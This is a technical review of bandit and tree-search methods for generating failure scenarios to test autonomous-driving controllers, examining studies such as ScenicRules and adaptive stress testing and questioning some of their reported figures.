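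A smaller bonus may be reasonable, since UCB1's bonus is too wide for a few hundred runs. But the reduction depends on the number and ranking of the rules, which have nothing to do with how much a bucket's results vary. Adding a rule at the top of the list roughly doubles $e_{\max}$, which makes the search explore less even if $\delta$ stays the same.

### Separate samplers for separate stages

Each stage of a run has its own rulebook and its own sampler, with its own $E$ and $C$. After a simulation, the software cuts the run into stages, evaluates each stage under its own rules and sends the result to that stage's sampler. The samplers take turns in a fixed order, each generating $N$ runs per turn.

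The stages are therefore not arms, so a stage in which the car never fails gets as many runs as one in which it often fails. This is wasteful, but letting a bandit divide the runs among stages would be risky here. In the obstruction example, every run in which the car gets past the obstruction breaks the lane rule, so a bandit rewarded for violations would tend to concentrate on the passing stage. Normalised error values ($e/e_{\max}$) wouldn't solve this, since Chang and colleagues warn that they may not be comparable between rulebooks.

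Separate samplers also require the tester to know the sequence of rulebooks in advance. This is impossible in one of the paper's scenarios, where a central manager lets cars through an intersection in order of arrival. Each arrival adds distance rules and a rule about the passing order. The order of arrivals differs between runs, so the software builds the rulebook after each simulation. A single "unified" sampler then receives the average of the stages' normalised error values, and $C$ grows by 1 per visit.

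The unified sampler found more than 100 types of counterexample at this intersection, the worst with a normalised error value of 0.959. But every run broke at least one rule, and the paper gives no result for Halton sampling there, so it's hard to say how much the bandit helped.

The paper also compares the two designs on a lane change, where the rulebooks are known in advance. Separate samplers produced counterexamples in 73.9% and 51.4% of runs in the two stages, and the unified sampler in 64.1% and 36.6%. Chang and colleagues attribute the higher rates to the separate samplers. But the unified sampler's $C$ isn't inflated, so at the same $\delta$ its bonus is about 1.7 times as large here, which may explain some of the gap.

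### The driving experiments

Besides the managed intersection, the driving experiments cover three scenarios with eight stages in all:

- **Obstruction.** The three stages described above.
- **Lane change.** The car first has to keep clear of one vehicle and reach the left lane. Once there, it has to keep clear of two others.
- **Intersection.** The car follows its lane to the intersection, turns right among four vehicles and a pedestrian, and then follows the new lane.

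The team used CARLA and Scenic's built-in Newtonian simulator, which has simple physics. Each parameter had five buckets, and $\delta$ was 2. The paper reports three random seeds with 300 runs each, or 900 runs per stage, but every percentage reported for the intersection is a multiple of one third of a percent, which suggests 300 runs rather than 900.

The baselines were Halton sampling and the 2021 bandit, adapted to work stage by stage. In the table, "worst" means the share of runs that reached the highest error value found in that stage.

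| Stage | Counterexamples, %: new / 2021 / Halton | Worst, %: new / 2021 / Halton |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction, approach | 31.3 / 16.9 / 10.0 | 31.3 / 16.9 / 10.0 |
| Obstruction, passing | 100 / 100 / 100 | 58.8 / 50.1 / 27.3 |
| Obstruction, afterwards | 57.1 / 75.3 / 29.9 | 57.1 / 75.3 / 29.9 |
| Lane change, before | 73.9 / 63.4 / 67.1 | 15.4 / 10.6 / 9.6 |
| Lane change, after | 51.4 / 44.8 / 33.3 | 45.0 / 43.2 / 27.9 |
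| Intersection, approach | 99.0 / 98.7 / 97.7 | 7.7 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Intersection, turn | 98.0 / 95.3 / 93.0 | 20.7 / 17.0 / 15.3 |
| Intersection, afterwards | 62.0 / 61.7 / 57.0 | 4.0 / 3.3 / 2.0 |

Averaged over the eight stages, 71.6% of the new sampler's runs were counterexamples, compared with 69.5% for the 2021 bandit and 61.0% for Halton sampling. The new sampler did better than the 2021 bandit in seven of the eight stages, counting the passing stage, where the two differ only in their share of worst runs. Some of the leads are tiny (99.0% against 98.7% is a difference of one run in 300), and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between seeds.

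The highest error value in each stage was the same for all three methods, so neither bandit found a more serious combination of violations than Halton sampling did. At the intersection, the three maxima were 11/15, 81/83 and 13/15 of the possible total. The weights imply that these runs broke every rule except the one about staying within the drivable area. The bandits produced such runs more often, which helps a team that wants many examples.

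The two largest gaps between the bandits are in the approach and final stages of the obstruction scenario, and they go in opposite directions. Every counterexample in both stages had the maximum error value, so the old sampler could not have overvalued lesser violations or erased earlier discoveries. The gaps must have another cause, perhaps the change from raw counts to averages, or luck. The experiments never vary one part of the score alone, so they don't show how much the error weights contribute.

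The case for dividing the run into stages is stronger. Chang and colleagues also ran the search with each scenario's rules merged into one fixed rulebook. In the obstruction scenario, only 5.7% of these runs crossed the line too early, fewer than with Halton sampling. A likely reason is that the lane rule gave every run the same reward, leaving only the avoidance rule, which favours late lane changes, to guide the search. Over all eight stages, the new sampler with merged rules averaged 62.3% counterexamples, barely above Halton's 61.0%.

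To see the effect of $\delta$, the team ran the first stage of the lane change with values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Larger values spread the tests more evenly and lowered the average normalised error value, which stayed between about 0.30 and 0.38. The 2021 bandit and Halton sampling averaged 0.28 and 0.29 in that stage. But its rulebook has only two rules, so the inflated $C$ does little harm there. The distortion is much larger at the intersection, as a calculation for a bucket with 60 of 300 runs shows:

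| Stage | Rules | $e_{\max}$ | Bonus at $\delta = 2$ | $\delta$ for UCB1's bonus (0.44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change, either stage | 2 | 3 | 0.25 | 6 |
| Intersection, approach | 4 | 15 | 0.11 | 30 |
| Intersection, turn | 7 | 83 | 0.05 | 166 |
| Intersection, afterwards | 5 | 15 | 0.11 | 30 |

On the lane change, the paper tests some values of $\delta$ that give a smaller bonus than UCB1's and some that give a larger one. It reports no such test for the intersection turn, where matching UCB1's bonus would take a $\delta$ 83 times the one used.

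Chang and colleagues also describe their sampler as faster. It took 8.8 seconds per test at the intersection, compared with 11.2 for the 2021 bandit and 14.2 for Halton sampling. Computing the next Halton point takes almost no time, so the difference probably comes from the simulations, for instance from how long the chosen scenarios last.

### Scripted drivers

Chang and colleagues do not name a learned driving controller, and their description suggests a hand-written script. In the obstruction scenario, the search sets the car's own target speed and the distance from the obstruction at which it starts to change lanes. The car adjusts its acceleration according to how far its speed is from the target. Scenic supplies similar ready-made behaviours.

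As a result, a counterexample may not show a bad decision by a controller. The search can produce an early crossing by telling the car to change lanes early, which reveals only a bad setting in the script. Many of the violations are also mild. The reported averages imply that, in the first stage of the lane change, nearly 60% of the new sampler's runs broke a rule only by failing to reach the left lane. In 2026, with the ScenicRules benchmark, the same group first reported results for a learned controller scored by error values.

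## ScenicRules and the division of tests among scenario families, 2026

ScenicRules is a benchmark of 19 driving rules and 227 scenario families, each family written as a Scenic program. Chang and colleagues used it to test two controllers, one rule-based and one learned. As in the group's earlier experiments, a bandit chose the parameter values within each program. But every program got 30 runs, regardless of how the controller performed in it. A second bandit could decide how many runs each program gets.

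### Nineteen rules and 227 programs

The rules include avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, keeping clear of other vehicles, staying on the road, obeying the speed limit, reaching the destination and giving passengers a smooth ride. Each rule has a pass-or-fail test and a score for the size of the violation. For a crash with another vehicle, the score is the kinetic energy the two vehicles lose.

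Nineteen rules allow more than $10^{35}$ orders of priority, so the team sorted them into seven groups and ranked the groups. To check the ranking, they used a dataset in which people had compared pairs of trajectories through the same scene. The rulebook matched the collective human preference 80.9% of the time. The typical annotator matched that preference about 84% of the time, so there wasn't much room to do better. The team left the lowest-ranked groups, progress and comfort, out of the check.

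The 200 common programs cover ordinary manoeuvres. Half have two other vehicles, and the other half also have a pedestrian. Combining the possible manoeuvres and starting positions gives 1,616 programs without a pedestrian and 3,232 with one. The team picked 100 from each set by repeatedly adding the program least like those already chosen. They compared programs by giving each a short code, with one entry for the ego car's manoeuvre and two for each other road user (where it starts and what it does), and counting the entries that differed.

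Every rejected program differs from its nearest selected one in at most two entries. The team takes this as evidence that the selection represents the whole space, but changing two entries can replace one road user completely, for example by swapping a car that changes lanes just ahead for an oncoming car that turns left.

The 27 near-accident programs come from collision reports that autonomous vehicle operators filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. A language model turned a one-paragraph description of each collision into a Scenic program in about 30 seconds, and most programs needed only minor corrections by hand.

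### Results for the two controllers

The rule-based controller follows a given path using PID control, a standard feedback formula that corrects steering and speed based on the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The learned controller comes with MetaDrive, the simulator used for all the runs. MetaDrive's developers trained the controller with proximal policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps each change to the network small.

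In the table, "vulnerable" means pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users. Error values are normalised, so a run that breaks every rule scores 1.

| Programs | Controller | Average error | Highest error | Counterexamples | Distinct combinations of broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, none vulnerable | Rule-based | 0.127 | 0.979 | 76.6% | 168 |
| | Learned | 0.134 | 0.995 | 96.9% | 205 |
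| Common, some vulnerable | Rule-based | 0.124 | 0.979 | 86.4% | 291 |
| | Learned | 0.161 | 0.933 | 97.7% | 350 |
| Near-accident, none vulnerable | Rule-based | 0.470 | 0.999 | 99.3% | 144 |
| | Learned | 0.252 | 0.979 | 96.5% | 100 |
| Near-accident, some vulnerable | Rule-based | 0.265 | 0.658 | 98.0% | 32 |
| | Learned | 0.105 | 0.657 | 92.7% | 40 |

On the common programs without vulnerable road users, the share of runs with at least one rule violation was 20 percentage points higher for the learned controller than for the rule-based planner. Their average errors were almost the same, so most of the extra violations must have been minor. On the near-accident programs, the learned controller's average error was about half the rule-based planner's or less.

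That may mean the learned controller handles emergencies better. A planner that mainly tracks a path is likely to hit whatever blocks it, which would explain the 0.470. But a near-accident program recreates a moment when two road users were about to meet, and a controller that drives more slowly or strays from the route may never reach that moment. The error values don't distinguish avoiding a danger from missing it by accident. The bandit also adapted to each controller's failures, so the two controllers faced different concrete scenarios from the same programs.

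Chang and colleagues report no random or Halton search on the benchmark, so the high counterexample rates don't show whether the bandit found more violations than an unguided search would have. Where 97% of the runs are counterexamples, random sampling may well have done no worse, because there are so many rules to break. The highest error values are also weak evidence, since each is the maximum of many runs, and in the 2024 experiments Halton sampling reached the same maximum as the bandits in every stage. The bandit may have raised the average error or the number of distinct combinations, but measuring this would take a second set of runs with random parameter values.

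### UCB over whole programs

Equal division requires 227 × 30 = 6,810 runs per controller. At 20 seconds each, running them one after another takes about 38 hours. The near-accident programs account for only 810 of these runs, or 4.5 hours.

A second bandit would treat each program as an arm and start by running every program a few times. If the sampler inside each program divides every parameter into five buckets, as in the 2024 experiments, five runs are enough to try each bucket once. Across all programs, that is 1,135 runs, a sixth of the budget. After that, the second bandit would pick the program for each run, the program's own sampler would choose the parameter values, and both would update their records after the run.

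How far this moves the budget depends on how much the programs differ. Suppose the reward is the normalised error value, and the averages are 0.13 for every common program and 0.40 for every near-accident program, which is close to the rule-based planner's results. The same balancing calculation as for the four families earlier, again ignoring luck, divides the 6,810 runs like this:

| Runs per program | Equal division | UCB1 | KL-UCB |
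|---|---|---|---|
| Common (200 programs) | 30 | 26 | 19 |
| Near-accident (27 programs) | 30 | 58 | 113 |

UCB1 shifts the budget only modestly, because its exploration bonus is still 0.77 at 30 runs per program. It would shift even less for the learned controller, where the averages are 0.15 for common programs and 0.22 for near-accident ones. Each common program would get 29 runs and each near-accident program would get 35.

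The tester wouldn't learn much even from the larger shift, since the near-accident programs are dangerous by design. Nobody knows beforehand which of the 200 common programs are hard for a particular controller. Using a separate bandit for each group would focus the search on those unknown differences.

Stacking one bandit on another complicates selection because a program's average reward should rise as its inner sampler learns where the controller fails. A program that looks harmless after five runs may not look so after thirty, and a narrow bonus such as KL-UCB's may give it too few runs for the failures to show.

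A benchmark also has a good reason to divide runs equally, because the overall averages of controllers tested on different mixes of programs aren't comparable. Averaging within each program first, and then across programs, would solve most of this problem, but programs with few runs would contribute noisy averages. A team debugging one controller doesn't need to compare controllers, so it can move runs wherever they are most useful.

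### Rewards that still separate families

A pass-or-fail reward, earned by breaking any rule, works badly here. The learned controller passed only about 200 of its 6,810 runs, so even a perfect division of the budget could raise its count of counterexamples by only 3%. Its counterexample rates in the four groups of programs differ by no more than 5 percentage points, while UCB1's bonus at 30 runs is 77 points, so the upper bandit would divide the runs almost equally. If it ran some programs more often, they would be those in which the controller reliably breaks some rule, however trivial.

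An invented example with 30 runs per program shows how much the choice of reward matters:

| Program | Runs that break any rule | Runs with a collision | Combinations of broken rules seen exactly once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn on an empty road | **30** | 0 | 0 |
| Oncoming car turns left | 29 | **9** | 4 |
| Car cuts in | 28 | 2 | **7** |

All three programs have the same bonus, so the average reward decides which runs next. If the reward counts any broken rule, the bandit returns to the empty-road program, where the car clips its lane boundary on every turn. If it counts only collisions, the bandit picks the oncoming-car program. If it counts new kinds of failure, the bandit picks the cut-in program.

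Collisions are the easiest of these measures to defend, but a good controller rarely has one, and when failures are rare UCB1 divides the tests nearly equally. Error values use all the rules and vary more between the groups of programs, with averages from 0.105 to 0.470. But they depend on how many rules apply, which is 14 without vulnerable road users and 19 with them. If the rules were strictly ordered, with collisions involving pedestrians first and collisions between vehicles second, a run that broke only the vehicle-collision rule would score 0.50 without a pedestrian and 0.25 with one. An upper bandit would then give more tests to programs without pedestrians for no good reason.

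A tester can instead fix the importance of each family in advance. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) does this for AI agents that use software tools. Every test scenario has an impact score, and a trial's reward is that score if the agent fails and zero otherwise. For driving, a pedestrian crossing on a fast road could have a higher score than a car park. The method also describes each scenario by 17 features taken from the task definition, which provide information for allocating trials before the first one is run. The codes that Chang and colleagues used to select programs could serve the same purpose. If a controller has hit left-turning cars in three programs, a fourth program with the same manoeuvre should be run early.

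The upper bandit could use Good-UCB to reward new failure modes. It could count combinations of broken rules, which ScenicRules already records. In one ScenicRules program, the ego car goes straight through an intersection while an oncoming car turns left. In one run, the ego car fails to yield and crashes. In another, it swerves, avoids the crash and leaves the drivable area on the wrong side of the road. The combinations of broken rules distinguish these two failures. But 14 rules allow 16,383 combinations with at least one broken rule, and two otherwise identical crashes count as different if one also involved harsh braking. Counting only combinations of the most important rules would remove much of this noise.

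Another way to reward variety is to measure the distance between failures. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), whose test tasks include the driving benchmark nuPlan, scores a set of $k$ severe failures $x^1,\dots,x^k$ by

$$C_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i,j}\left\|x^i-x^j\right\|^2$$

It calls this an average pairwise distance, but the formula divides by the number of failures, $k$, while the number of pairs grows with $k^2$. If half the failures lie at one point and half at another a distance $D$ away, the score is $kD^2/2$, which keeps rising as the search repeats the same two failures. Dividing by $k^2$ instead would prevent this increase. A distance also requires scenarios with the same parameters, so it is easier to use within one family than between a roundabout and a motorway.

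These rewards help only if the failures are real. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a method for deciding when to stop a test campaign, addresses simulators that generate traffic with a neural network. Such a simulator can produce a crash that no controller could have avoided, or fail to produce the requested conditions, such as generating a daytime scene with only cars when the request was for a pedestrian at night. In the main experiment, with two learned planners, 56 of 360 requested runs gave only partial evidence. A bandit rewarded for every crash would send more runs to whichever family the simulator handles worst. Cui and colleagues count a failure only if it is plausible, new and not caused by the simulator.

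Their proposed stopping rule could also free runs for other families. It lets testing of a family stop when recent runs have added little new coverage and few new valid failure modes, and the confidence interval for the family's failure rate is narrow enough. But if a controller fails in half the runs, narrowing a 95% interval to a width of 10 percentage points takes about 384 runs, or just over two hours at 20 seconds each. Doing this for all 227 programs would take 20 days.

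To decide whether a controller is ready, it may be more useful to know every family whose failure rate exceeds a tolerable level than to know only the worst one. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) uses threshold bandits, which try to find every arm whose average exceeds a set level. Applied to driving families, such a method would spend most of its runs on those with failure rates near the threshold. It would soon stop testing a family in which the controller nearly always crashes, whereas UCB1 would keep returning to it.

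### Whole families as arms in published work

A search of preprints found no driving study in which a bandit chooses among whole scenario families. Dividing tests equally among families seems to be the usual practice. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021) used VerifAI's bandit sampler within each scenario family and generated 120 concrete scenarios per family. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023), which covers training controllers rather than testing them, first picks one of seven types of ordinary traffic with equal probability, then draws the parameters.

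*SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord and colleagues, 2023) is the nearest driving case. The researchers took ten scenario types from crash reports involving autonomous vehicles and used eight to train the search. Within each type, a separate bandit for each parameter chose its value by Thompson sampling. Other bandits chose the simulator's settings, such as the camera's viewing distance, to find ones that needed less computation but still gave the same outcome as an accurate simulation. The scenario type was drawn uniformly at random. Schlichting and colleagues note that any other distribution would work, so using a bandit to choose the type would be a small change.

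With uniformly drawn parameters and accurate simulation, 17% of runs ended in failure. After 500 training iterations, the best of three versions found failures in 74% of runs, and each run took a quarter of the time. Better scenario selection and faster simulation each contributed a factor of about four to the reported 18-fold speed-up. The other two versions achieved speed-ups of about 9 and 8 times. The tested car used a learned network to detect objects in camera images, but it followed a fixed path and braked according to a hand-written rule.

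Software testers have gone further with fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unexpected inputs to make it crash. In *Fuzzing at Scale*, Nikolić and Jain (2024) asked how to share processor time among many programs, which is the same problem as sharing simulations among scenario families. The usual scheduler gives every program equal time, while their schedulers give more to programs in which fuzzing has already reached a lot of code, assuming that past progress predicts future progress. The advantage over equal time was up to 30%, about as large as the typical gap between the best and worst fuzzers.

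They then ran their best scheduler on 5,467 Ubuntu programs for three days with each of two fuzzers on a 30-core machine, and found 4,908 bugs in 675 of the programs. Each fuzzer had only about 24 minutes of processor time per program, but a fuzzer can often run a program hundreds of times a second, while a driving simulator would complete 72 runs in 24 minutes. The choice of reward applies to driving tests better than these numbers do. Reaching the same code twice adds nothing to coverage, so the scheduler earns no further reward by repeating one failure.

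In *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024), the arms are whole test generators. The task is to work out how a software system behaves by testing it, and the bandit method EXP3 more often chooses generators that have produced useful tests. EXP3 is one of the nonstochastic methods mentioned earlier, so it would also suit an upper bandit whose inner samplers keep improving.

*QuickScope* (2026), which searches for the hardest questions in language model benchmarks, is the closest match in structure. The benchmarks generate new questions from configurations, much as a scenario family generates concrete scenarios, and an upper-confidence-bound rule selects which configuration to sample next. A tester with many parallel simulators has to choose several tests before the first results arrive, and plain UCB1 would put them all in the same family. *QuickScope* avoids this by treating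 each test already in the batch as if it had returned a low reward. Its configuration's score falls quickly, so the batch spreads over more configurations. A search over the 227 ScenicRules programs would need a similar method to finish in less than 38 hours.

### Families from crash records

All of this assumes a list of families, and no division of the budget can find failures outside that list. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) creates each family from a single source scenario by varying one measured factor and keeping the rest constant. There is little need for a bandit within such a family. If a controller fails whenever a gap is shorter than some value and passes otherwise, halving a 40-metre range nine times locates that value to within 8 centimetres.

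*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) starts from the crash reports that operators of automated vehicles file with NHTSA. These reports are more relevant to a learned controller than the 2007 list of human crashes, although they too reflect where and how companies drive their cars. Of 2,295 records, 1,911 had a readable description. Parashar and Fan kept only the 235 in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because their simulator could easily reproduce those movements.

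A template in their method combines four facts: the type of road, whether there was a work zone, and the movement of each of the two vehicles. In the records, 14 of the 25 permitted templates occurred. One template, in which both vehicles go straight through an intersection with no work zone, accounts for 104 of the 235 crashes. Only 9 crashes happened in work zones.

To choose 20 tests, Parashar and Fan grouped the records by template and by the wording of their descriptions, using k-means clustering, which sorts points into a set number of compact groups. They made one scenario per cluster, and the 20 clusters covered 11 of the 14 templates. For each cluster, a language model rewrote a crash description and turned it into simulator settings. If the first run ended without a collision, the model adjusted the settings once to make the encounter closer. This adjustment reduced the minimum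 gap in 14 of 16 cases.

The scenarios are less closely tied to real crashes than the method's name suggests. The records for one cluster contained no useful description, so the language model made one up. Parashar and Fan count 17 of the 20 scenarios as faithful to their templates, but some of the rewritten descriptions contradict the templates. In one, the tested car goes straight instead of turning left.

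Parashar and Fan tested only MetaDrive's version of the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model. They report collisions in four of the 20 scenarios on the first run, and all four contained a work zone. Three of the work zones were intended, and the language model had added the fourth by mistake. Parashar and Fan observe that the controller reacts less to traffic cones than to vehicles and often hits the cones. Twenty tests drawn in proportion to the records would on average have included fewer than one work zone, so the clustering made this weakness much easier to find.

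They suggest passing the templates on to other search methods, and a bandit could use them as arms. Fourteen templates would suit it better than 227 programs, because dividing 6,810 runs equally would give each template about 486, enough to reduce UCB1's bonus to 0.19. But Parashar and Fan's clustering split the intersection template with 104 crashes into four groups, and if a controller failed in only one of them, the template's average would hide most of the problem.

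## Upper confidence bounds in tree search over other road users' actions

In the driving searches described so far, the tester fixes parameters such as a pedestrian's walking speed before a run begins. A script can make the pedestrian react to the car, but the search can't intervene during the run. A scenario can instead be a sequence of actions, with the search choosing at each time step whether the pedestrian walks on, speeds up or slows down. This allows situations that few testers would write into a scenario family, such as a pedestrian who hesitates at the kerb and steps out just as the car stops braking. But three options at each of 50 time steps give about $7 \times 10^{23}$ sequences, far too many to treat each as an arm.

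Monte Carlo tree search avoids this problem by pooling the results of sequences that begin with the same actions. In effect, it treats each decision as a bandit problem whose arms are the possible next actions.

### A bandit at every decision

The root of the tree is the start of the run. Each branch is an action, and each node is the situation that a particular series of actions leads to. Every run of the simulator goes through four steps:

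1. Selection: starting at the root, the search picks one action after another by an upper-confidence-bound rule until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds one new action there.
3. Simulation: it plays the rest of the run with random actions.
4. Update: it adds the run's reward to the average of every action chosen inside the tree.

The selection rule gives action $a$ at node $s$ the score

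$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average reward of the runs that took this action at this node, $N(s,a)$ is their number, and $N(s)$ is the number of runs that have chosen any action there. With $c = \sqrt{2}$, the bonus is the same as in UCB1.

Here is an invented tree after 20 choices at the root, with $c = 1$. The reward is 1 for a collision and otherwise lies between 0 and 1, depending on how close the car came to the pedestrian.

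| Decision | Action | Runs | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Walk on | 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| | Speed up | 6 | 0.60 | 0.71 | **1.31** |
| | Slow down | 4 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| Step 2, after speeding up | Walk on | 3 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.43 |
| | Speed up again | 1 | 0.30 | 1.27 | 1.57 |
| | Slow down | 1 | 0.60 | 1.27 | **1.87** |

(Step 2 has five runs rather than six because the first run that sped up created the node and continued at random.)

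The search picks "speed up" and then "slow down". The tree has no actions after that point yet, so the search adds a third, say "walk on", and chooses the remaining actions at random. Suppose the car narrowly misses the pedestrian and the run earns 0.90. The average for slowing down at step 2 rises from 0.60 to 0.75, and the average for speeding up at step 1 rises from 0.60 to 0.64. The averages for the other branches do not change.

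UCB1's regret theorem doesn't apply directly to tree search, because an action's expected reward changes as the search improves its choices further down the tree. The estimates are known to converge on the best sequence as the number of runs grows without limit, but this gives little assurance for a search limited to a few hundred runs. As with whole scenario families, an action's low average reward can hide a rare crash, in this case further down the tree.

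### Continuous actions

A pedestrian's acceleration can take any value within a range, so a node has infinitely many possible actions. A search that tried every action once before repeating any would never get past the first step.

Progressive widening limits how fast new actions enter the tree. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) adds a new random action at a node only while the node has fewer than $kN^\alpha$ actions, where $N$ is the number of visits to the node. Otherwise the search picks among the existing actions by their scores. With $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, the values used in two of the paper's experiments, a node has about 4 actions after 10 visits, 25 after 100 and 177 after 1,000.

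Those settings widen the tree quickly. If 1,000 runs were spread evenly over 177 first actions, each would get fewer than six, and the tree would be only a few levels deep, so most of a 50-step run would be random. The bonus concentrates some runs on better branches, but a deep tree would need a smaller $\alpha$. With $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, 1,000 visits allow about 32 actions, with around 31 runs each.

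Another approach divides the range of actions into regions and uses tree search to choose among them. *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) does this and uses an optimiser to find good values within the chosen regions. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports that the tree search helped less when the optimiser was CMA-ES, the hill climber from the 2019 bandit experiments, because CMA-ES already does some exploration.

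### Searching for likely failures

A search that controls other road users can nearly always cause a crash. An oncoming car can swerve across the centreline at the last moment, and no controller could avoid it. Lee and colleagues therefore look for the most likely failure, given a probability model of how the surroundings behave. They call the method adaptive stress testing. The reward at each step is

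$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \ln p(a \mid s) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a constant bonus, $d$ measures how far the run was from a failure, and $p(a \mid s)$ is the probability density of the action. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the highest total belongs to the most probable sequence.

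The first application was ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Tree search and random simulation ran for equal computing time on a laptop. As that time increased, tree search found near mid-air collisions in a growing share of 100 starting situations, while random simulation found none. In a separate search of 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 runs each, tree search found 25 near mid-air collisions. Some occurred because the system gave all three aircraft the same climb instruction, a fault the developers already knew about.

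Lee and colleagues also ran the search on two systems at once and rewarded it when only one of them failed. Of 27,000 sequences, 28 led to a near-collision with ACAS X but not with its predecessor, and 39 did so only with the predecessor. The same method would be useful for a learned driving controller after retraining, since it looks directly for situations that the old version handled and the new one doesn't.

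### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning at a crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to driving. A car approaches a pedestrian crossing at about 25 mph, and one or two pedestrians are about to cross. The car's rule-based controller, a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, brakes for the nearest pedestrian in the road and ignores anyone still on the kerb. At each time step the search sets six numbers per pedestrian: two for acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.

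A run that ends in a collision scores 0 on its last step, and a run that ends without one loses 10,000 points plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian. Each step before the last subtracts $\ln(1+M)$, where $M$ is the distance of the action from the average action, measured in standard deviations. Under the average action, a pedestrian keeps walking at a constant velocity.

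This cost is only a stand-in for the log-probability, and it can rank a less likely sequence above a more likely one. Ten steps that are each one standard deviation from average cost $10\ln 2 = 6.9$. One step that is ten standard deviations out, followed by nine average ones, costs $\ln 11 = 2.4$, so the search ranks it higher. Under the normal distribution in the pedestrian model, this second sequence has a lower probability density than the first by a factor of $e^{45}$, or about $10^{19}$. Lee and colleagues' version avoids this problem by using the log-probability itself.

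Koren and colleagues compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose the pedestrians' actions. A section below covers trained adversaries of this kind. A reward closer to zero means a more likely collision by the measure above.

| Start | Tree search: simulator steps | Deep RL: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Same, without noise cost | Deep RL: reward |
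|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from lane centre | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from lane centre | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −104 | −52 |

The gap in simulator steps is smaller than the reported figures suggest. Koren and colleagues multiplied the average number of steps in a tree search by 100, to represent the number of searches needed for confidence in the result. A single search took about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16.1 million steps on average in the three cases, so in the second case it reached a collision in far fewer steps than the neural network used. Even with the multiplication, their statement that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the steps is wrong for that case. The counts also aren't directly comparable, because the tree search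 count ends at the first collision, while the network's count covers training until it settled on a solution.

Deep reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage in reward, partly because of how the tree search generates actions. The tree search picks a random seed, a number that fixes all the random draws for that step, so it can't keep a useful acceleration while setting the measurement errors to zero. Six ordinary draws from a normal distribution are together about 2.4 standard deviations from the average, which lowers the reward by roughly 1.2 points per step. The network can choose near-zero noise at every step. Even without the noise penalty, the network's collisions scored better in all three cases.

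Only the middle case reveals a fault in the car. The pedestrian walks into the road at a normal pace, and the car reacts too late because it ignored them on the kerb. In the other two, the pedestrian turns towards the car, and Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian.

Later work at Stanford has mostly kept the formulation and replaced the tree with a neural network. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial lorry planner that selects paths by a hierarchy of rules and then optimises them numerically. As another vehicle cuts in ahead of the lorry, the search adds errors to the lorry's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random noise caused no collision in 2,000 runs, which puts the failure rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. In the same test, the Intelligent Driver Model crashed 40.1%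 of the time. After 1,000 training runs with soft actor-critic, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. The lorry study is better evidence than the crossing test that the approach works on serious driving software, but it didn't use tree search, and the planner isn't known to be learned.

### An upper bound for exploring and a lower bound for deciding

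*Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (Li, Deng and Sun, 2026) uses tree search to control the steering and acceleration of one vehicle in SUMO, a traffic simulator. All the other vehicles follow SUMO's extended version of the Intelligent Driver Model, so they react to what that vehicle does. The method is "map-agnostic" because it accepts a map of any place, and Li, Deng and Sun imported street maps of four accident-prone areas of Hong Kong.

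Li and colleagues reward collisions and add a bonus for new kinds. They subtract penalties for harsh acceleration, sharp turns, straying from the lane centre and driving dangerously close to others. These penalties serve the same purpose as the probability model in adaptive stress testing.

At first, the search selects actions by the usual upper confidence bound. Deeper in the tree, or once a node and all its children have enough visits, it switches to a lower confidence bound:

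$$Q(s,a) - c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

The bonus for uncertain actions is useful while the search is still learning. When the search has to settle on a final sequence, though, an action that merely might be good is a poor choice. Here are the step 2 actions of the small tree again, after the run that earned 0.90:

| Action at step 2 | Runs | Average | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
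| Walk on | 3 | 0.70 | 1.47 | **−0.07** |
| Speed up again | 1 | 0.30 | 1.64 | −1.04 |
| Slow down | 2 | 0.75 | **1.70** | −0.20 |

Slowing down has the highest average and the highest upper bound, so it gets the next run. If the search stopped now and chose the action with the highest lower bound, it would choose walking on, because its average is only slightly lower and comes from one more run than slowing down has had.

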